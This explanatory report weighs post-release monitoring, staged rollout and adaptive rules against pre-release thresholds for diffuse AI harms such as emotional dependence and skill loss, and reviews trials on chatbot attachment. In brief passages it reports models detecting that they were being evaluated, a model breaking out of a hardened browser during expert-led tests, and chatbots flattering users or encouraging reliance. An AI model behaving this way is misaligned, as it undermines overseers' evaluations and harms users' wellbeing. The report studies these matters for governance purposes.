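# Monitoring and adjustable rules as alternatives to pre-release tests for diffuse AI harms

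## What diffuse AI harms are and when rules can act on them

Most safety rules for advanced artificial intelligence rely on tests before release. A company measures whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and if the result is high enough, the company must add protections or hold the model back. Other harms build up slowly after release, across everyone who uses the product. People may rely on chatbots for companionship, lose skills they no longer practice, or hear fewer views that differ from their own. Some researchers, regulators and companies want to govern these harms by monitoring systems in use, releasing them in stages and changing the rules as evidence arrives.

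A diffuse harm consists of many small effects on many people, with no single event or step at which anyone could block it. Suppose that a chatbot takes two minutes a day out of the time each user spends with friends. No user would notice. With 100 million users the loss comes to more than three million hours a day. (Whether it is a harm at all depends on what people got in return, which is part of the difficulty.)

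Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe a closely related idea, accumulative risk, which develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of people's exchanges with AI. Unlike a diffuse harm, which needs a population, an accumulative harm can affect a single person. Li and colleagues imagine a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, the assistant may pick up which explanations the user accepts and supply more of them. They offer this as an illustration and do not claim that every system behaves this way.

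The usual contrast to a diffuse harm is a biological weapon, whose maker has to get past a bottleneck, a hard technical step without which the plan fails. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release, divides the making of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Someone who cannot produce the agent in quantity has no weapon, so the company can check whether its model gets a novice past the hard stages and block that help if it does. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar distinction. One motivated person might use AI to do what used to take a team of experts, whereas the risks from AI's spread through social and economic systems can arise without any single AI system behaving badly.

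The two kinds of harm can overlap. A suicide after months of reliance on a chatbot is an event that a coroner can investigate, but the earlier reliance, in that user and many others, is diffuse.

### Dependence, lost skills and narrowed information

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, a post from October 2025, lists emotional reliance on AI alongside psychosis, mania and self-harm as a focus of the company's safety work. Counting lonely users would not show whether chatbots harm them, because people may turn to chatbots when they are already lonely, and Li and colleagues point to studies in which AI companions made people feel less lonely for a while. An average effect could also mislead, since it could be near zero even if a minority were badly affected. In research on adolescents that Li and colleagues cite, social media use was associated with higher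 well-being for some, lower well-being for others, and little or no difference for the rest.

Loss of skills leaves even less of a trace, because it comes from people no longer doing something. A junior programmer who has an assistant write every routine function still gets the work done but gets less practice. One employer would hardly notice. If most juniors in a profession worked this way, the shortage of people able to check the assistant's output might show up years later, when nobody could tell which product or which month had caused it.

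The best evidence that information narrows comes from social media, where users with similar views cluster together and information spreads selectively among them. Every post in a feed can therefore be acceptable while the range of views stays small. The evidence for chatbots is weaker. The legal scholar Noam Kolt cites a finding that more powerful models were more likely to give answers that reinforced a user's own preferences, but this doesn't show whether anyone's views narrowed as a result. Kolt also argues that the firms that build AI systems have little incentive to guard against diffuse harms to society because they do not bear the cost.

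### How a capability threshold works

A pre-deployment threshold is a test result or capability level, set before release, that determines whether or how a company may release a model. OpenAI's rule for biology is an example.

OpenAI's process begins with a threat model, an account of who could do severe harm with the system and how. To find out what the model can do, rather than what it usually does, staff then test it in the strongest form an attacker could plausibly obtain, on its highest settings and in a version that almost never refuses. Automated tests have score levels set in advance, and slower studies, such as laboratory trials or work with human experts, check what the scores mean. A model has "High" capability in biology if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Models that reach this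 level must have safeguards in place before release, and those that reach a higher level, "Critical," must also have them during development. An internal advisory group weighs all the evidence rather than relying on the scores alone, and OpenAI's leadership makes the decision.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a recent case from cybersecurity. On September 1, 2026, the company announced that its Astra model was the first to meet the Critical threshold. Astra had a perfect score on a benchmark in which models write working attacks for known software flaws. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, staff built a new set of 20 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development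 and release while it strengthened the safeguards. When the company tested attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Every part of this procedure depends on a step that a tester can act out in advance. The model gives dangerous help on request, so an employee can pose as an attacker and check whether it does. Harm that develops across a population over three years cannot be acted out this way.

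Diffuse harms fit poorly with the criteria in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which applies thresholds only to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate in effect or beyond remedy. A diffuse harm could be large enough to count as severe. The bar is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a loss of $300 to each of a billion people would meet it. Measurability is a bigger obstacle because it requires a capability that closely tracks the potential for harm. The capability behind emotional dependence is roughly the ability to hold a warm and attentive conversation, which also makes the product useful. The effects are also slow. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, saying it did not fit. The company's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, identifies monitoring after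 release as the better way to handle many risks of manipulation.

Some testing for diffuse harm happens before release, through propensity tests, which measure what a model tends to do, such as flattering users, rather than what it can do. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes an October 2025 update to ChatGPT. With that update, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, the company introduced a test in which another model grades whether replies break its policies on unhealthy emotional dependence. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1* system card (a report published with a model), the test is now part of the review before each release. It catches bad replies but cannot catch the pattern that worries Li and colleagues, in which each reply looks fine to an outside reviewer.

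A threshold also constrains a developer only as long as the developer keeps its promise to act on it. Under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could deploy a model that was well short of the next threshold, or one that had passed it with the required safeguards in place. The company had also promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that a developer that stopped alone would fall behind less careful rivals. Its existing safeguards stayed in force.

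### The points at which a rule can act

Before training, a regulator knows almost nothing about how a model will behave, so the law uses the amount of training computation as a proxy. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations pose systemic risk, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. A developer can calculate this figure from its plans, but the figure gives no information about who will use the model or for what.

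Before release, a rule can demand capability and propensity tests of the kinds just described.

During rollout, a rule can set the number of users. In a staged rollout, a company releases a system to a growing share of users and decides at each stage whether to continue, hold or withdraw. OpenAI planned something similar for Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions, opening them to a small group of testers before a wider group of defenders. In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tries out a product under supervision for a limited time, with relaxed or tailored rules.

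After release, three further tools become available:

- Post-deployment monitoring is the continuing collection of evidence about how people use a released system and what effects it has. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, divide the evidence into where companies have built models into their products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. They want governments to link all three. A rise in incidents means little without knowing how much use rose.
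- A systemic risk audit is an outside check on how a large service has assessed and reduced the risks it poses to society as a whole. The model is the EU's Digital Services Act, whose strictest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- Adaptive regulation means rules written with a planned way to tighten or loosen them as evidence arrives. The plan is what distinguishes it from ordinary amendment. Anthropic has revised its scaling policy repeatedly, but a revision prompted by what competitors are doing is a different thing from one prompted by a finding about harm.

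People other than the developer and the regulator can act at this point too. Kolt notes that soon after ChatGPT launched, Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer each other's questions, banned answers written by it because they looked reliable but were often wrong, and there were too many to check one by one. But a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, gives up much of its own ability to act later. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately, and Stein and colleagues note that data on its use becomes hard to collect.

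"Systemic risk" means different things in different texts. In the Digital Services Act, it means a society-wide risk arising from a very large service. In the EU AI Act, it refers to risks of the most capable general-purpose models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it for risks that arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy, which is the closest of these meanings to diffuse harm. OpenAI, writing to comply with the AI Act and a California law, uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, which leaves out many small, separate losses even if their total is large.

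### Collingridge's dilemma

Acting early and acting late both have drawbacks. The classic statement of this problem is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), in which the British scholar David Collingridge argued that while a technology is young enough to control, people cannot know enough about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his account of what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow." Collingridge called this entrenchment. Diffuse harms fit this description closely. Users' dependence on an AI system, for example, cannot be measured before release, and by the time there are enough users to measure it, their habits and other firms' products have formed around the system.

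Collingridge thought the dilemma was manageable. According to Genus and Stirling's summary, he advised keeping several options open and preferring technologies whose mistakes come to light quickly and are cheap to correct. He called the expense of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost, and found that large units, long lead times, heavy capital investment and specialized infrastructure all raise it. Chatbots are an odd case by these measures because training one takes enormous capital, yet the update that OpenAI tested for emotional reliance replaced a version of ChatGPT's default model that was only seven weeks old. Developers can change a chatbot's replies fairly cheaply, but what users have come to expect from those replies is probably harder to change.

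The dilemma has proved less severe in practice than its bleakest reading suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that tests it against four decades of mostly environmental and safety regulation, counts civil aviation, nuclear power and much pollution control as successes. Regulators let millions of polluting cars onto the road and cut their emissions afterward, which worked because the physics and chemistry were familiar and the damage in the meantime was repairable. The article finds three kinds of risk harder to manage: those that work through a newly discovered mechanism of harm, those that depend heavily on how people respond to a technology, and those from technologies too broad and shifting to define, such as artificial intelligence. Diffuse AI harms fall into the last two kinds. Regulators learn about them late because they have to wait for behavior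 to change, and they then have to control how people use the product instead of the product itself, where enforcement is scattered and rules soon touch on personal liberty.

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) traces the dilemma to three assumptions, about time, knowledge and power, and notes that Collingridge was not very specific about what counts as "early" or "late." For software, this leaves room for a useful middle period. A chatbot that has reached one percent of its eventual users, for example, is already producing evidence and is still easy to withdraw. Staged rollout depends on this period existing and on the harm appearing before it ends.

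## The argument for relying on monitoring after release

The case for governing diffuse harms after release has four premises:

1. Whether a diffuse harm occurs depends on how many people use a system, what they use it for and in what circumstances.
2. Tests before release observe none of these things.
3. Evidence of diffuse harm therefore exists only after release.
4. Rules should follow the evidence.

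The conclusion is that regulators should monitor the effects of models after release and write rules based on what they find, instead of requiring models to pass a test for diffuse harm before release.

Diffuse harm depends on use, scale and context almost by definition, since only a population can suffer it. Stein and colleagues give an example from hiring. Screening software that marks down certain names may keep an applicant from getting one job. If most large employers screen with the same few models, the same applicant may fail everywhere, and only data on which employers use which model would reveal this.

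The claim that tests reveal none of this is mostly right. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives several reasons why test results may not hold after release. Testers work in controlled settings, a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a sepsis prediction tool made by the software company Epic, which looked accurate in internal validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. But a trial at a few outside hospitals before sale would probably have revealed the problem, so the example shows poor testing at least as much as the limits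 of testing.

Some evidence about diffuse harms can still be gathered before release. A company could pay 2,000 people to use a chatbot for a month and observe how they use it, though this would not show what happens when 100 million people do. Pre-release tests could also measure something that predicts later harm. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves most or all new drugs in some fields based on surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for the outcome people care about. Tumor growth, for example, can stand in for survival. A test of a model's propensity to encourage emotional reliance might work the same way, but researchers would first need data from released models to show that those with bad scores go on to have more dependent users.

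Those data can come from an earlier version, which weakens the claim that evidence exists only after release. When a developer replaces its default model every few weeks, data from one version are evidence about the next before its release. The claim was true of ChatGPT in 2022, which had no close predecessor, but it is less true of each update since.

### What NIST found about monitoring

Release produces evidence only if somebody collects it. For the NIST study, staff held three workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 200 people from government, industry and universities, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the comments and excerpts into six categories of monitoring and a list of gaps and obstacles. Rao and colleagues found wide agreement that monitoring is necessary, but they describe its best practices, validated methods and common vocabulary as "nascent."

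The gaps are especially serious for diffuse harm. In the category covering large-scale impacts, participants were still asking how to define an impact, and measures of whether a system benefits people were not widely used. Incident databases record events, and the study cites doubts about whether they can capture harm that is spread across thousands of people and may be unobservable in any one of them. Delayed effects require long-term tracking, which is expensive. One participant complained that field studies could wait months for approval, and another expected only unhappy users to answer pop-up surveys. To keep the project manageable, Rao and colleagues also left out society-wide indicators and economic trends, where a loss of skills across a profession would probably show up.

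*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, cites the study by Rao and colleagues as finding that far more resources and attention go to assessment before release than to performance afterward. That may well be true, but Rao and colleagues did not measure spending or staff time on either. Their closest evidence of neglect is that monitoring of how people interact with AI systems took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which they read as a possible sign that researchers have underexplored it.

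An advocate of monitoring can reasonably treat all this as a list of things to build. But until someone builds them, a regulator that gave up pre-release tests would be replacing a weak tool with one that barely exists for diffuse harms.

### From "tests are insufficient" to "tests should not gate release"

"Rules should follow the evidence" could mean that rules should change when evidence arrives, which few people would dispute. The argument depends on the stronger claim that no binding rule should apply until evidence of harm arrives. That is a claim about who should bear the risk while the harms are uncertain, and the other premises don't support it.

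A test can also be worth requiring even if it is insufficient. A driving test doesn't cover 20 years of driving in the rain, but examiners can still use it to fail candidates who run red lights.

Even a poor test can be worth using to block releases. Suppose that ten of 100 planned releases would cause serious diffuse harm, and that a test catches three of the ten and wrongly holds up six of the other 90. It misses most of the harmful releases, and most of its alarms are false. Leaving aside the cost of the test, blocking releases on its results is still worthwhile if one harmful release does more damage to society than two needless delays. This comparison should count only the harm that monitoring would have failed to stop. The case against a gate therefore gets stronger as monitoring gets faster and more reliable, and it also depends on how often tests raise false alarms and how much damage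 delays do. An advocate of dropping the gate would need estimates of all of these, and the argument's four premises include none.

### What the main proposals ask for

The best-known proposals for more monitoring do not go that far. Stein and colleagues say that pre-release information is insufficient, but they do not ask regulators to stop acting on it. They are mainly concerned with who should collect the rest. Companies have little incentive to share what they know about use, and outside researchers mostly have to work from public data, so Stein and colleagues want governments to take the lead. Officials could begin by asking for simple figures, such as the number of users and the volume of use by sector and region. If voluntary requests failed, they could use legal powers like those of the UK's statistics office, which can compel businesses to answer surveys. The paper cites mixed results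 from other industries. Accident monitoring and investigation sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries, which suggests that collecting information does little good where nobody can act on it.

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States collect adverse event reports, which are structured reports that harm may have followed the use of an AI system. It presents these as a complement to testing, suited to a government with much less information and money than the companies. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for fiscal year 2024, while Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. But the proposal fits diffuse harms poorly. At first, companies would have to report only severe, narrowly defined events, and reporting lesser harms would be voluntary. Someone whose unaided writing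 has slowly become worse may not notice, and has no specific event to report.

Other researchers put less weight on information and more on society's ability to cope. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) contrast limits on which AI capabilities exist and who gets them with adaptation, which reduces the damage once capabilities have spread. They expect limits to become less practical as training gets cheaper. The computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models using more computation than GPT-3 did. Limits can also block good uses, as when students can't get answers from a model that refuses questions about virology. Adaptation can make a harmful use harder, protect people from it or repair the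 damage afterward.

Bernardi and colleagues nevertheless warn against reading their paper as a call to put less emphasis on limiting capabilities. They count staged release as one of those limits because it controls who can use a system, so a regulator that replaced tests with staged release would still, by their definition, be restricting access to capabilities.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defenses that do not depend on restricting access. For instance, a profession that required its juniors to practice regularly without an AI assistant would be better protected against lost skills, whichever model they used. They accept that slowing change can give people time to shape a technology's effects, but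 object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. Their argument is a good reason to spend more on resilience, but it does not settle whether a particular model should have to pass a test before release.

Carpenter and Ezell come closest to arguing against required pre-release tests. They examine approval regulation, in which a regulator requires tests and can veto a product based on the results. This works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product (a molecule), the company responsible and the tests it has run, and because decades of research have shown where to look for harm, such as in the liver. AI systems meet these conditions poorly. Customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after release, the company that deploys it may not be the one that built it, and nobody has a full list of what could go wrong. They do not rule out approval for AI, since the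 conditions might develop over time; drug regulation took most of a century to reach its present form.

Some of Carpenter and Ezell's objections also apply to monitoring. A regulator can combine reports of harm only if it knows that the reports concern the same product. The two point out that this is difficult because AI systems vary and change. If an assistant changes every few weeks and each business customer gives it different instructions, a thousand reports of dependence could describe a hundred different products.

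### The case for thresholds and the burden of proof

A threshold has the advantage of applying before the entrenchment that Collingridge described, while a product has no users to disappoint and no revenue to protect. Drug regulation offers some evidence that this timing matters. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a veto leads firms to test more, because the regulator usually sets a higher bar for release than they would set for themselves. The regulator's influence over firms seems to weaken after approval. Companies made 85 commitments to carry out further studies of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, they had fulfilled only 26 and had submitted another eight for review. These figures cover only one year's drugs, but a new AI regulator would probably struggle more than the FDA, which is experienced and can take products off the market.

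With a threshold, a company also knows in advance what result it needs, and outsiders can check whether it got there. But a clear target is easier to game. Gasser and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which wrote software that recognized emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. In AI, benchmark questions have leaked into training data, as OpenAI disclosed for GPT-4, which makes it hard to tell ability from familiarity with the questions. Gasser and colleagues expect the measures used in monitoring to become less reliable in similar ways, so this is not a reason to prefer monitoring. The problem more specific to diffuse harm is that a threshold would measure the wrong thing. For example, the share of replies that encourage reliance is a poor measure of how many people come to rely on the product.

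The more serious dispute is over who bears the burden of proof. If a company must pass a test before release, it can't sell the product without evidence of safety, and it has to pay for the studies that might provide it. Under monitoring alone, the company can keep selling the product unless a regulator or an injured user finds proof of harm. Evidence about a diffuse harm may stay weak for years, and during that time the burden of proof in effect determines whether the product is sold.

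Advocates of monitoring reply that if tests before release cannot detect diffuse harm, no company can prove that its product will not cause any. A rule requiring such proof would either block every chatbot or become a paperwork requirement. This is a strong objection to requiring proof of safety, but a much weaker one to a test that only looks for known warning signs.

Developers can also bear the burden of proof after release. A law could let a company sell a chatbot before anyone knows whether users become dependent on it, provided that the company pays for independent studies of the question. The law could end the permission to sell if the studies did not arrive on time. The studies' independence matters because Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality when the incentives are wrong.

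### Whether "monitor later" becomes "never regulate"

Critics of monitoring suspect that a promise to regulate later means no regulation. American drug law began with something like monitoring alone. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the federal government inspect drugs already on sale and remove them. Manufacturers could sell most drugs without showing evidence of safety until 1938, after more than 100 people had died from Elixir Sulfanilamide, which nobody had tested for safety. They did not have to prove that a drug worked until 1962. Cybersecurity followed a similar path. After the Morris worm disrupted the early internet in 1988, the US government helped set up a center to coordinate responses, but Congress did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents until 2022.

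Stronger rules did come in both cases, so "never" is an exaggeration, but they took decades. The pressure for drug testing also came from a highly visible disaster. Diffuse harms produce no such event, which makes the critics' worry more serious here than the history of drugs alone would suggest. Gailmard and colleagues also observe that the US Congress has passed no major technology regulation in recent years, even on issues with support from both parties.

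Other cases are more encouraging. California has amended its data breach law several times to cover newly sensitive information, such as biometric identifiers. European drug regulation was once laxer than American regulation, but many observers now consider it stricter. In both cases, governments already had a law in force and officials responsible for it. A plan to monitor first and legislate from scratch later would have neither, so the critics are probably right about that kind of plan.

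The usual reply is that regulators can require both tests and monitoring. The EU's AI Act already does so for systems it classes as high-risk, which must meet legal requirements before sale and are subject to surveillance and incident reporting afterward. Drug law works in much the same way. Requiring approval before release could also make monitoring more reliable. AI companies release new models every few months, so a regulator could refuse the next model until the studies promised for the last one had arrived. However, drug companies also have new products waiting for approval, and they still left most of their promised studies unfinished in the 2008 group. The regulator would have to make the studies a formal condition of the next approval and be willing to enforce it.

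Requiring both pre-release tests and monitoring has drawbacks. The same small staff has to run two systems, and if signs of harm appear later, a company whose model passed the test may argue that the regulator has already cleared it. The test also has to be limited to what a company can show before release. For diffuse harms, the company would probably have to show that its model does not flatter users or encourage them to depend on it, and then find out after release whether they came to depend on it anyway.

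## Deciding which harms to test for before release and which to monitor afterwards

A regulator that requires both tests and monitoring still has to decide which harms to look for at which stage. Five questions help to sort them:

1. Does the harm run through behavior that is visible in single conversations? If so, testers can look for that behavior before release.
2. Does it appear within weeks? If so, a short trial with paid participants, or the first stage of a rollout, may be long enough to detect it.
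3. Does it depend on how many people use the system, or on what other systems do? If so, a small trial will not reproduce it.
4. Is it reversible? If not, waiting for proof is more dangerous, and weak evidence from before release counts for more.
5. Can the developer fix it by changing the model? If not, even an accurate test leaves the developer nothing to do except withhold the model.

The answers in the table are judgments, and several could change with better evidence.

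| Harm | Visible in single conversations? | Appears within weeks? | Depends on scale or other systems? | Reversible? | Fixable in the model? | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery of users | Yes | Yes | Little | Mostly | Yes | Mainly before release |
| Manipulation | Partly | Sometimes | Yes, for public opinion | Varies | Largely | Both |
| Emotional dependence | Partly | Early signs do | Probably somewhat | Unknown | Partly | Replies before release, users afterward |
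| Loss of skills | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, across a profession | Slowly, if at all | Partly | Mainly after release |
| Job displacement | No | Rarely | Yes | Slowly and at a cost | No | After release, in labor statistics |

Flattery is the easy case because it can be recognized in a single reply, such as one that praises a hopeless business plan, regardless of how many people use the chatbot. The developer can also restore an older version, as OpenAI did within days when a 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users too much.

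Testers can check before release whether a model manipulates people, for example by lying to them or pressuring them into a purchase. A slight political slant may be invisible in one conversation, but testers could find it by running thousands. Whether the slant moves an election depends on how many voters use the same model, and no test of the model alone can measure that.

In discussing loss of skills, Williams and Scurrell (2026) distinguish in *The Watchtower Imperative* between handing over skills people have already mastered and handing over skills they are still learning. They expect the second to interfere with learning, but treat this as a hypothesis because nobody has systematically documented it among people early in their careers. They propose tracking over time how well people perform without assistance. Records of chatbot use can't provide this information, because people have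 to be given a task to do without the assistant.

A test could show that a model can do a bookkeeper's work, but whether bookkeepers lose their jobs depends on employers, wages and demand. The developer also cannot remove the effect on jobs without making the model worse at bookkeeping.

### When a rule applies and when someone checks it

Choosing whether to address a harm before or after release involves two decisions. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) separates the stage that a rule targets from the stage at which the regulator checks compliance. A rule can target the period before training (for instance, by banning the use of certain data), the finished model before deployment, or the results of deployment. The regulator can check at that stage or at any later one. In US discrimination law, the check often comes later than the stage the rule targets. If an employer's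 screening tool selects men at a higher rate than women, the gap prompts an inquiry into whether the employer had a business justification for the tool. The rule concerns how the employer chose the tool, but the check comes after people have lost out.

Gillis and colleagues show the trade-off with a lender that must choose between a risky and a conservative lending model. Its training data give it some idea of whether the economy will hold up. The risky model always earns the lender more, but the regulator wants it only when the outlook is good. The regulator has four options:

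- With no rule, the lender always picks the risky model, and the regulator's average payoff is 2, in arbitrary units.
- If the regulator punishes every bad result severely, the lender always picks the conservative model, because a downturn could ruin even a sensible choice. The payoff is still 2.
- If the regulator inspects every model before deployment, it can insist on the right one each time. The payoff is 2.75 minus the cost of an inspection, *c*.
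- If the regulator inspects only after a bad result, and punishes only a lender whose choice was wrong given what it knew, the payoff is 2.75 − *c*/4. The lender now chooses correctly to avoid the penalty, and bad luck leads to an inspection only a quarter of the time.

Checking late is cheaper here and prevents just as much harm, but only because everyone sees the bad result at once. The regulator might never see a diffuse harm. With the example's numbers, a lender that knew a downturn was coming would break the rule if the chance of discovery fell below one in eight. If the penalty only took away its profit, the lender would break the rule whenever that chance was below one in two. A late check therefore needs either good monitoring or very large penalties.

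The example also shows why a rule based only on results would work badly for emotional dependence. A companion app that attracts lonely people will have lonely users whatever its developer does, just as a careful lender will have defaults in a recession. It makes more sense to write a rule about how the model behaves, then test the model against it before release and again if users appear to be doing badly.

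### The evidence on emotional dependence

According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until it began working with a team at MIT, nearly two years after launching it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the resulting trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

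*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The two questions the researchers registered in advance were about voice and topic, not heavy use. Most use was also light, at a little over five minutes a day on average.

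The randomized comparisons were less alarming. After controlling for time spent, people who used either voice were slightly less dependent than people who typed. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who could choose freely, but less dependent. Voice users talked for longer, so controlling for time may hide part of the voice's effect. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial could not show the effect of a month without one. On average, loneliness and contact with other people both fell a little, but the holidays or the season could explain both changes.

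Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, analyzed the same 981 people's answers about whom they would choose to talk to about personal matters; people could choose both AI and a human. Over the month, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned personal topics and by 9.5 points among those given a free choice, but fell by 1.2 points among those assigned impersonal topics. Because the researchers assigned topics at random, these differences are good evidence that personal conversations cause the shift, at least in what people say they would do.

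This result is hard to reconcile with the first analysis, in which people with personal topics scored lower on dependence than people with a free choice of topic. A regulator would have found personal conversations reassuring if it had used the dependence questionnaire to measure harm, but worrying if it had used the question about preferences.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran two larger trials that varied the model itself. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to produce five versions that ranged from cold and formal to eager for a relationship with the user. In one trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of these versions every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

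People who talked to the friendlier versions for four weeks reported 6 points more sadness on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and more desire for future AI companionship. Yet the friendlier versions lost much of their appeal over the weeks, and users' emotional and social health was no better or worse than with the colder ones. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a friendlier version rather than a colder one, one more person came to want the AI more while liking it less. A single conversation with a friendlier version had no detectable effect on the desire for AI companionship a month later. A one-session test could therefore miss the effect even with real participants.

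A month is still short for a harm that may take years to develop. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy involvement tended to last, and people who were still heavily involved reported lower well-being, which the researchers attribute mainly to less time with other people in person. But the associations are small, and almost two-thirds of the original group are missing from the second survey. That survey also measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so it can't rule out that some people turned to the app after their social lives had shrunk for other reasons.

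*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), however, summarizes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion made no overall difference to loneliness or relationships, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming. So there is fairly strong evidence that weeks of personal conversation can make people more attached to a chatbot, but much weaker evidence that this leaves them lonelier or unhappier.

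None of these studies shows how common dependence is among ordinary users. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The company gave the same figure for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania. A rate of 0.15% is 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users.

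OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially. A detection system that wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand would produce two-thirds of the 0.15%. A weekly figure also cannot show whether the same people stay attached for months or different people each have a bad week, and only the first looks much like dependence.

### What a test of replies can catch

This evidence gives somewhat firmer answers to the five questions for emotional dependence. Some of the behavior that encourages it is visible in single replies. Attachment can grow within four weeks, though any effect on well-being may take longer. The trials studied people one at a time, so nobody knows whether the harm gets worse when a person's friends also spend a lot of time with chatbots. It is also unclear whether attachment fades once people stop using them. The developer can at least change how friendly the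 model is, as Kirk and colleagues did.

Before release, a propensity test can catch a model that encourages users to drop their friends. OpenAI's test for emotional reliance, for example, uses more than 1,000 difficult conversations, and the October 2025 model update raised the share of acceptable replies from 50% to 97%. The standard for an acceptable reply is somewhat unclear, since the clinicians who judged replies on mental health, reliance and suicide for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

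It is less clear that acceptable replies prevent dependence. In the ChatGPT trial, Shi and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer AI afterward if the chatbot had often validated their feelings, expressed affection or shown empathy. This is a correlation, and people with more troubles to share probably received more sympathy. But most graders would reward validation and empathy, and a chatbot without them would be worse at comforting people. Stricter grading may not help much if the replies that produce attachment are also good ones.

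Kirk and colleagues come closer to a surrogate endpoint of the kind used in drug approval. They scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on relationship-seeking behaviour, and placed the scores on the same scale as the versions in their trial. The scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Attachment was highest with versions that had moderate scores, and the highest-scoring version put people off. A regulator that capped the score would therefore have to know the score at which attachment peaks. In the trial, the peak was somewhat above the score of a typical 2025 model, so raising such a model's score would at first have increased attachment. The peak may be different for other models, since the trial used a single model much smaller than the leading ones.

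Williams and Scurrell argue that static tests before release cannot detect dependence even in principle, because it builds up over months. This is true of tests that only grade text, but too strong as a claim about everything a company could do before release, such as running a four-week trial on an unreleased model. A month-long trial still cannot show whether people stay attached for a year and see less of their friends as a result, so somebody has to follow the same people after release.

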